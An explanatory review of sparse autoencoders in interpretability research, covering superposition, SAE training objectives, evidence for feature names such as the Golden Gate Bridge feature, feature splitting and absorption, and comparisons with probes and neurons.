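# Sparse autoencoder features in vision, language, DNA and robot models

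## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its features get names

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one. It rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few parts taken from a large learned collection. People then look at which inputs each part appears on and give it a name, such as "Arabic script" or "green texture". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. It became popular for language models in 2023, and researchers have since used it on models that process images, DNA and robot camera feeds. Each name is a hypothesis about what happens inside the larger network, and many errors can arise in getting from the numbers to the name.

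### Activations, neurons and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. An activation is the list that one layer outputs for one piece of input, such as a token (a word or part of a word), a patch of an image or a single base of DNA. An activation with 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and in many layers each coordinate is the output of one unit, or neuron.

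Reading an activation one neuron at a time works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Knowing that such a neuron is active therefore tells an observer very little. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Towards Monosemanticity*: a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

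One proposed cause is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference. If the directions for "French" and "dog" overlap by 0.1, an activation that contains "French" at strength 2 also appears to contain "dog" at strength 0.2. When most concepts are absent from most inputs, few of these errors occur at once, and a later step in the network can discard the small values.

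In the smallest case, a single number represents two concepts, A and B, as the strength of A minus the strength of B. Keeping only positive values recovers A, and flipping the sign before doing the same recovers B. This fails only on inputs that contain both concepts. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general result that, as the two concepts become rarer, a decoder with this cut-off at zero recovers almost all of the variance of each, while a purely linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

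Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks on synthetic data to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, but when they were usually absent, it stored more than two in overlapping directions. They call it very unclear how far this result generalises to real networks.

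Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can keep all its feature directions at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on only one context, the network predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two contexts, the network always guesses between two tokens, but the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

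The case against reading neurons is less settled than it was. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in a language model's fully connected layers are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes recent work in which some meaningful features have a more complicated shape than a single direction. SAEs rest on the assumption that directions are the right units, which probably fits some concepts well and others poorly.

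### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for an activation with d coordinates. An SAE has a dictionary of n directions in the same space, usually with n much larger than d. Bricken and colleagues, for example, worked mainly with 4,096 directions for a layer of 512 neurons. The encoder turns the activation into a code f:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

E is a matrix with one row for each feature, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code has n numbers, one for each feature, and each number gives the strength at which that feature is on. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

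x̂ = Df + b

Each column of the matrix D is one direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies every direction by its number in the code, adds up the results and adds back the offset. A feature, in the sense that matters for everything below, is one such direction together with its number. Training adjusts E, D, a and b to make the following loss small on average over a very large set of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

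loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original coordinates and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the numbers in the code, multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every input. With it, using a feature lowers the loss only if the feature reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most numbers in the code end up at zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a high λ gives codes with few active features but loses information, while a low λ gives accurate codes that are harder to interpret. Training uses no labels, and the loss doesn't measure whether a feature is meaningful.

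The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, halving every number in the code and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the SAE can lower the penalty just by rescaling. Researchers prevent this either by fixing every direction at length 1 or, as in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), by multiplying each number by the length of its direction before adding up the penalty. Second, the penalty shrinks the numbers in the code, so they systematically understate how strongly features are on. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 should have the value 2, the SAE minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, the feature comes out at 1.8.

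TopK autoencoders avoid both problems by dropping the penalty. The encoder computes its n numbers, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus, in practice, a small term that discourages unused features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this rule on GPT-4 with 16 million features. They found that TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, and they could set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a good λ.

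A fixed k forces the same number of features on every input, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces a method that instead keeps the m × k largest numbers across a batch of m inputs, so some inputs get more than k features and others fewer. In their tests, some inputs used a single feature and others more than 80. During training, whether a feature stays on depends on which other inputs are in the batch, which would make the feature awkward to interpret. After training, they therefore replace the rule with one fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept in a number of batches. At the same average sparsity, BatchTopK rebuilt activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. Against JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, the results on Gemma 2 2B were mixed. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda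 did not directly measure whether people could interpret the resulting features.

Large dictionaries also contain dead features, which stop firing during training. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could be dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reset dead features periodically, pointing them toward inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly.

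### Why good reconstruction can find the wrong parts

Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional space has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the network produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), the SAE can rebuild it exactly as 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), with an L1 penalty of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, or as 2 times (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 2. Both reconstructions have zero error, so the single direction is better because its penalty is lower. It is also better than any exact mixture of the three, because each unit of the third direction replaces 0.6 of the first and 0.8 of the second, which lowers the penalty by 0.4. TopK with k = 1 gives the same answer.

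Now suppose the network did combine the first two directions, with (1, 0) standing for "red" and (0, 1) for "round", and that later layers read the two separately. If red, round things in about this proportion are common in the data, training favors learning the third direction, and someone who looks at the inputs that activate it will call it "tomato", even though the network may have no such unit. An SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly from a very sparse code and still have found the wrong parts.

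Making the dictionary bigger does not fix this. When directions of length 1 combine to rebuild an activation, the sparsity penalty is at least the activation's length, which is 2 in the example. A dictionary with a direction pointing at every activation would therefore minimize both terms of the loss, but it would just be a list of the data. Gao and colleagues make the same point about an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature, which rebuilds everything but has no structure. They therefore also judged their dictionaries by other measures, including whether features matched known concepts and whether switching one off changed only a few of the model's predictions.

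### From natural images to network activations

Sparse coding predates its use on neural networks. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to small edges at particular positions and angles. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of learned basis functions, and minimised the squared error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. The SAE loss differs only in its details. They learned 192 basis functions from 16 × 16 pixel patches, cut from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Most of these functions looked like short oriented edges at various scales, similar to the cells' receptive fields.

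They also tested the method on artificial images built from known parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered the case of more basis functions than dimensions, in which sparsity selects only the functions needed to represent a given image. Nearly all modern SAE dictionaries are of this kind. SAEs differ mainly in the encoder. Olshausen and Field searched for the best weights for each image, while an SAE computes its code in one pass. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder on purpose, because a powerful search might find features that the network itself cannot access.

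For years people trained sparse autoencoders on raw data. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) introduced the rule of keeping only the k highest values and applied it to small images of handwritten digits and toys. They judged the codes by how well a classifier could use them. More recently, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of another, already trained network instead of on pixels.

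An edge feature learned from pixels is a finding about photographs, while one learned from an image classifier's activations is supposed to be a finding about the classifier. But activations are computed from data, and regularities in the data can reappear in them whether or not the network uses those regularities. Bricken and colleagues say that their features could in theory reflect structure in the training data alone. Training an SAE on activations therefore makes a claim about the network possible, but further tests have to support it.

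### Four kinds of evidence for a name

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the feature, which is a number, from the concept, which is a quality of the input that someone can describe in words. Matching a feature to a concept is a separate step that usually starts with the inputs on which the feature is strongest. A person can read these inputs and look for what they share. Because a dictionary may have millions of features, a language model can do this instead, using texts on which the feature has high values and texts on which it has low ones.

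A feature's strongest examples are useful for suggesting names, and they can expose a name that is plainly wrong. They are weak evidence that a plausible name is right, because they come from the top of the feature's range. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in a small language model. Above a value of 5, 98% of the tokens on which it fired were Arabic, but at its lowest values only 25% were. A page of top examples would have made the feature look specific to Arabic. Top examples also leave out inputs where the concept is present but the feature stays off, so they easily lead to names that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave the explanation "stop" a high score, although the feature does not fire on most other uses of the word.

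Comparing a feature with labels is a stricter test. Someone marks which inputs contain the concept, without reference to the feature, and then compares those labels with the inputs on which the feature fires. For example, the concept might be present in 50 of 1,000 inputs, and the feature might fire on 30 of those 50 and on 10 others.

- Precision is the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present: 30 of 40, or 75%.
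- Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It is high only when both are high.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random input with the concept gets a higher value than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

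By these definitions, the name "stop" has high precision and low recall. Some papers, including Gao and colleagues' paper, swap the two terms because they treat the name as a prediction of when the feature fires.

Precision, recall and F1 depend on the threshold above which a feature counts as on, and raising that threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. AUROC needs no threshold, but it can make a detector of rare things look better than it is. If 10 of 10,000 cases are positive, and all 10 score above 99% of the negatives and below the remaining 1%, the AUROC is 0.99. But catching all 10 means accepting about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 9%. Precision is also hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is. The Arabic feature's precision of 81% over its whole range is impressive because Arabic made up only 0.13% of the tokens.

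A feature can have low recall and still be well named. The Arabic feature did not fire on a common Arabic prefix, but another Arabic feature did, so the dictionary had split the concept among several features. A more serious limit is that labelled data can test only the concepts someone thought to label. Gao and colleagues checked their dictionaries against 61 labelled datasets, taking the best-matching feature for each, and they concede that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Choosing the best of many thousands of features can also produce a match by chance, which a second test on new data would help detect. Even a perfect match shows only that the information is present in the activation. Shi and colleagues, in their grading of such claims, note that the network does not necessarily use a feature that words describe well.

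Steering directly tests how the model uses a feature. The researcher raises the feature's value, holds it constant or removes the feature while the model runs, then checks whether the output changes as expected from its name. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. In the examples they examined, the only tokens that became more likely without the feature were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The SAE's training did not use the model's outputs, so this result was independent support for the name.

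Steering can still confirm a wrong name. In the two-dimensional example, adding one unit of "tomato" adds 0.6 of "red" and 0.8 of "round", so the model will presumably produce something red and round. Removing the feature from (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0, 0), which removes both qualities. Both results fit the name "tomato", even though the network has only "red" and "round". Changing the two coordinates separately would help to distinguish a single "tomato" feature from separate "red" and "round" features, but the researcher must first suspect that there are two. Raising a feature far above its usual values may also put the network in a state that no real input produces. The output then shows what the direction can do, but not whether the network relies on it for ordinary inputs.

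The remaining kind of evidence is comparison with controls, in which the researcher runs the same test on something that ought to fail it. The choice of control depends on the rival explanation. To check whether the SAE merely rediscovered a neuron, the researcher compares the feature with the best-matching neuron. For the Arabic feature, that neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Comparison with a probe, a simple classifier trained with labels on the same activations, shows how much the SAE loses relative to a direct search for the concept. Networks with random weights are used to test whether a feature depends on what the network learned, and repeated training runs to test whether it depends on the accidents of one run.

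Random directions are perhaps the most instructive control, because they do better than one would expect. Olshausen and Field found that their measure of sparseness was already 7 for random basis functions, and training raised it to 20. Shi and colleagues describe recent work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. A high score on such an evaluation therefore cannot by itself show that training found the network's own features. Beating the control does not prove a name correct either, since "tomato" would easily beat a random direction.

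## Concepts in language models: the Golden Gate Bridge feature and later tests

Two groups showed in 2023 that sparse autoencoders could find features with recognisable meanings in language models. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a single-layer model, which is where the Arabic feature comes from. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers. They trained their SAEs mainly on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds its output to. This list has 512 numbers, or coordinates, in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. Reading coordinates one at a time is even less promising than reading neurons, because little in the model's design gives a single coordinate its own role.

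One feature that Cunningham and colleagues found fires mostly on apostrophes, though at low values it also fires on similar tokens, such as other punctuation. When they removed the feature, the prediction that fell most was "s", the letter that follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. The name "apostrophe" fits both the feature's input and its effect on the output, but it is too broad. The feature stays off on other apostrophes, such as those in "we'll" and "don't", for which the dictionary has two separate features. "Apostrophe before an s" would probably be a better name, as the effect on the output suggests.

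The researchers also tested whether SAE features isolate a behaviour better than other directions do. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a version that replaced Bob with another name, such as Vanessa, and saved the feature values. They then copied those values, a few features at a time, into a run on the original sentence and measured how close the predictions came to those for the altered one. To get equally close, SAE features needed fewer copies and smaller changes than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no advantage over principal components. The sparser dictionaries rebuilt activations less accurately, so they could not bring the predictions as close to the target.

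### Automated naming

To name thousands of features, Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues had published in 2023 for neurons. A language model receives text samples on which a feature fires and writes a short description of the feature. The model then receives only that description and some other text, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values, so 1 means perfect prediction and a useless description scores about 0.

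The features in one of the dictionaries are in arbitrary order, so the first five are an unselected sample. GPT-4 described one as firing on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns (score 0.57), and another as firing on the letter W and words that begin with it (0.55). The other three descriptions were "parts of individual names" (0.33), "legal terms and court case references" (0.19) and "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11). Each score is a correlation, and its square is the share of the variation that the prediction can account for after the best linear rescaling. That share is about a third for the number 5 and under 4% for the legal terms, although someone who saw only the "legal terms" description would have no reason to doubt it.

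Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from their SAE in this way, and 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal components and independent components (directions chosen to be statistically independent). SAE features scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. SAEs may work less well in late layers, or the late features may be best described by their effect on the output, which the naming procedure does not use.

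The procedure also tests recall poorly. The test text consists of passages on which the feature fires strongly and passages chosen at random. A rare concept will appear in almost none of the random passages, so the test seldom includes a case where the concept is present and the feature stays off. The name of a particular bridge therefore has very little chance of failing, whereas a name like "apostrophe" has some, because apostrophes are common.

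### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the layers of neurons, so training on it takes less compute, and they chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features may miss up to 35% of what the layer contains.

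One feature in the largest dictionary fires most strongly on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers named it based on the 20 text excerpts where it fired most strongly. To test the name, they took roughly 1,000 firings from across the feature's range and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the name matched each one, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). They also checked some of the ratings by hand. Opus rated the strong firings as highly consistent with the name. The weaker firings included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

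This tests precision, and the result resembles that for the Arabic feature. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons why the weak firings fit less well. The model may use low values for low confidence or for related ideas, the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, overlapping directions may interfere, or the feature's name may be slightly wrong. The ratings don't show which of these reasons apply. They are also limited evidence about other features, because the researchers picked this one and three others for being straightforward to interpret.

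They give no figure for recall. Recall is hard to measure because text about a concept is hard to collect without bias, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its name, in which case it should be off on some of that text. As a basic check, they ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every case the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average value of any feature, so it does not represent only the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". However, the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article is about as central an example as one could choose, so the check provides little evidence about passing mentions.

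The feature also fires on pictures of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, but the researchers trained the SAE only on activations from text, so the pictures test the feature's name on new data. However, the researchers show examples without giving rates, and a model trained on both text and images is a special case.

In the steering test, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest natural value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic later turned the result into a chatbot that, according to Peng and colleagues, always brought the bridge into its responses. The feature is normally inactive on the prompts used for steering, and the researchers had named it using only texts on which it is active. The result is therefore independent evidence that the feature's direction is related to the bridge. But because the value was so extreme, the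 test does not show what the feature contributes when someone asks about San Francisco.

Templeton and colleagues tested the names of some other features more thoroughly. One feature in the 1-million dictionary fired on a Python function in which someone had misspelt the variable "right" as "rihgt". It also fired on the same mistake in the programming languages C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire when "rihgt" appeared in English walking directions, which ruled out spelling mistakes in general. Because it also fired on a division by zero and on invalid inputs to a function, "errors in code" fitted better than "spelling mistakes in code". Steering supported this name too. When the researchers gave the model correct code and set the feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an invented error message. Given faulty code and a large negative value for the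 feature, it produced the output that the corrected code would have given. The researchers do not claim that the feature covers every error, and suspect that there are many other features for particular kinds of error.

A feature for addition passed a similar test. It fires on the name of a function that adds two numbers, even if the function does so by calling another one, but not on the name of a function that multiplies. When the researchers fixed the feature at five times its maximum while the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. This is the error to expect from an addition feature, and a vague connection with arithmetic would not have been enough to produce it.

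As a control, the researchers compared a random subset of features with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Claude 3 Opus also wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activations from those descriptions. The features scored significantly higher on average. A later comparison in smaller models found a much smaller gap between features and neurons.

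### Splitting and absorption

The available names depend on the size of the dictionary. The 1-million dictionary has one feature for San Francisco. The 4-million dictionary replaces it with two more specific features, and the 34-million dictionary with eleven. Bricken and colleagues had seen this in their small model and named it feature splitting. The statement "the model has a San Francisco feature" is therefore incomplete, because the researcher chose the dictionary size, and with it how finely the SAE divides up the city.

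Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that the smaller ones lack. A group of earthquake features appears in the two larger dictionaries but has no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even in the largest, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends mostly on how often it occurs in the training text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its word's frequency reached slightly less than 1 in N, where N is the number of live (not dead) features. The 34-million dictionary has about 12 million live features. At that rate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion.

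A model can represent a concept even if the sparse autoencoder has no feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. So the absence of a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept, and even weaker evidence when the concept is rare.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general feature stays in the dictionary and seems to work. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Suppose that the model represents the word "snake" as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for the animal. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives an equally good reconstruction with a value of only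 √2, or about 1.4. Training therefore favours a "snake" feature that includes the "starts with S" direction. The separate "starts with S" feature is then redundant on "snake" and stays off, but it still fires on other words that start with S.

The mechanism is the same as in the "tomato" example, but it damages a different feature. Every firing of "starts with S" is correct, so its top examples look convincing. But the feature arbitrarily fails to fire on some words that start with S, and these are likely to be common words because frequent concepts get their own features.

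### Comparisons with simpler methods

Finding a feature that matches a concept is less impressive if an easier method finds the concept more reliably. Peng and colleagues summarise two large evaluations from 2025 that compared sparse autoencoder features with easier methods.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks on text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained one classifier on the activations at the text's last token in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and another on the SAE's code for those activations. They repeated the comparison with few examples, with unbalanced classes and with some wrong labels. The classifier on the SAE's code did not beat the ordinary one in any of these settings.

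Peng and colleagues explain the result by noting that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. That would explain why the SAE cannot outperform the original activations when labelled data are plentiful, but not the results in the other settings. With only a few examples, a classifier that can choose from a list of meaningful features should have an advantage over one that has to find a direction in thousands of dimensions, if the list contains the right features. The lack of that advantage is more damaging to the case for SAEs than the result with plentiful data.

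The other evaluation is AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues. They generated texts that did or did not contain each of 500 concepts. They compared SAE features from Gemma-2-2B with other ways of detecting the concept, including a classifier on the activations, a count of the words in the text and a direct question to a language model. Four of the other methods, including the classifier and the direct question, outperformed the SAE.

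AxBench also tests steering. The model receives an ordinary request, such as a question about where to go today, and has to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answer. A language model judges whether the answer is fluent, relevant to the request and about the concept. For the SAE, the researchers picked the feature that best predicted whether a text contained the concept and increased its activation. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than this, and so did finetuning the model on answers that contain the concept. After these evaluations, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

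A feature can track the Golden Gate Bridge quite well and still perform worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples of that concept, so neither evaluation shows that a given feature's name is wrong. But both undermine the stronger idea that the SAE's directions are the model's own units, which any other method would have to search for. Peng and colleagues also cite a negative result on unlearning from Farrell and colleagues, who used SAEs to remove biosecurity-related knowledge from a model.

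Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, took a different baseline, the model's own neurons. In most language models, each layer contains a feed-forward part whose output has the form

output = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ + b

Here x is the input to the feed-forward part and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each neuron i compares x with a stored direction kᵢ, called the key. The result determines how much of another stored direction vᵢ, called the value, the neuron adds to the output. Keys and values have the same structure as an SAE's encoder and decoder, so one can treat each neuron as a feature and its value vector as the feature's direction, without further training.

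Ye and colleagues ran both kinds of feature through SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. They used SAEs that other researchers had trained on feed-forward outputs, and also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token. The results below are for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B (before the slash) and Llama-3.1-8B (after it).

| Test | SAE | All neurons | Ten most active neurons |
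|---|---|---|---|
| Automated naming score | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.81 |
| Accuracy of simple classifiers on a few features | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.83 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.70 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.16 / 0.24 |

The naming test here is easier than the one Cunningham and colleagues used, because the model only has to predict whether the feature fires. Even a network with random weights scored 0.68 and 0.66 on it, so the SAE's lead over the neurons is a fair part of its lead over a random network. Keeping only the ten most active neurons almost eliminates the SAE's lead over them. The neurons have better absorption scores, but the scores vary so much between settings that the difference is uncertain.

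One of the researchers also rated 50 random SAE features and 50 random neurons without being told which were which. Of the SAE features, 6 responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, 9 responded to a broader concept, and 35 had no clear pattern. For the neurons, the counts were 6, 8 and 36. These figures are rough because they come from one rater and only 50 features of each kind. The blinding was also imperfect, because the rater could recognise the neurons 86% of the time from the size and spread of their values. Still, 70% of the SAE features had no clear pattern, which suggests that the showcase examples from Claude 3 Sonnet give too favourable a picture of SAE features in general.

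A serious weakness of the neurons is that the ten most active ones capture only 16% to 24% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 59% to 70% for the SAE. They are easy to name partly because they leave out most of what the layer does. Using all the neurons restores the rest but lowers the naming score. The comparison also requires neurons, which the residual stream doesn't have. For an SAE trained there, such as the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the nearest equivalent would be the neurons of all the earlier layers, and Templeton and colleagues found that the SAE had a clear advantage over those. The two studies differ in the model, the layer and the scoring, and it isn't clear which of these accounts for the disagreement. The later evaluations used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they also don't show how the methods would compare on much larger ones.

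The methods can find different features even when their scores are similar. Ye and colleagues compared the neurons' value vectors with the directions of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Only 3% of the transcoder's features pointed in nearly the same direction as some neuron's value vector (a cosine similarity above 0.9), while 66% had no neuron with a similarity above 0.3. The transcoder may have separated concepts that are mixed together in single neurons, as intended, or it may have learned features that the layer doesn't have. Ye and colleagues say that their analysis cannot fully distinguish between these explanations.

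### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reply to the negative results by distinguishing two kinds of use for SAEs. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and wants to detect or produce it. Labels or a prompt can specify the concept directly, so an SAE has to compete with methods built for those tasks. In other work, the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and looks for concepts that answer it. A probe is little help here because the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to train it on, while an SAE supplies a long list of candidates.

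The position paper's main example is a method by one of its authors, Movva, and colleagues. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise each text), picks out the features that predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model name them. Each name becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain subject get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts, asking a language model directly, or the same procedure without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

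The other example concerns language models themselves. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". Right after the first line, features were already active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", which suggests that the model selects the rhyme before it writes the second line. Interventions on the model supported this. In the sum 36 + 59, they found one feature for the units digit 5 and another for problems of roughly 40 plus 50, and these combine to give 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for either. (The method was a close variant of the SAE.)

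This reply is persuasive for headlines, mainly because an error does little harm. Once the SAE has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the headlines for that concept directly and test whether it predicts clicks. This test doesn't use the feature, so the feature's gaps in recall don't affect it. The final claim is about headlines, so it can be true even if the feature's name described the feature poorly.

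Claims about the model lack this protection. A claim that the model had selected "rabbit" in advance depends on the feature, so the feature's name has to be right. To check the name, the researcher has to intervene on the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, because labelling more text is not enough. The known-or-unknown distinction therefore helps researchers decide when an SAE is worth trying, but not how much to believe what it finds.

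Peng and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that the most important problems may involve known concepts, in which case the negative results stand and SAEs deserve less attention. This objection applies to much of the interest in SAEs for AI safety. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, found features related to deception, flattery and security holes in code, but a monitor for deception would have to detect a concept that people can already name. (They also caution that a model can have a feature for lies without ever lying.) The second objection is that the division is too sharp, since SAEs could still become competitive on known concepts. Peng and colleagues agree, and cite several recent papers with better results.

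### What a feature does to the output

Nearly all the features so far were named for what activates them, but Templeton and colleagues give an example in which the most active features poorly explain the model's prediction. The model predicts "sad" as the next word of a text in which John says he wants to be alone and which ends with "John feels". Apart from features tied to the start of the text, the three with the highest average values were for "be" in "want to be", the word "alone", and a desire to be alone. The two features whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" were the one for a desire to be alone and one for sadness, which was not among the three most active.

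Arad and colleagues reported in 2025 that some SAE features mainly capture patterns in the input, while others have an understandable effect on the output. A feature that detects the Golden Gate Bridge well does not necessarily make the model talk about it. AxBench chose each steering feature by how well it predicted the concept in text, which may partly explain the SAE's poor steering results.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) read a feature's effect from the model's weights, without running the model on any text. In its last step, a language model compares the residual stream with a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing a feature's direction with these token directions shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. One feature in Gemma-2-9B raises the probability of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng counted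 a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models passed all three cut-offs. The exact share means little, because the researchers set each cut-off at the median of one chosen layer. In that layer, an eighth of the features would pass if the three measures were unrelated, and half would pass if they were identical. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it hardly changed when the researchers moved the cut-offs. In the Gemma models, semantic features are most common near the beginning and the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features respond to particular input tokens, but almost none have a coherent effect on output tokens. In the final layer, more than half have such an effect.

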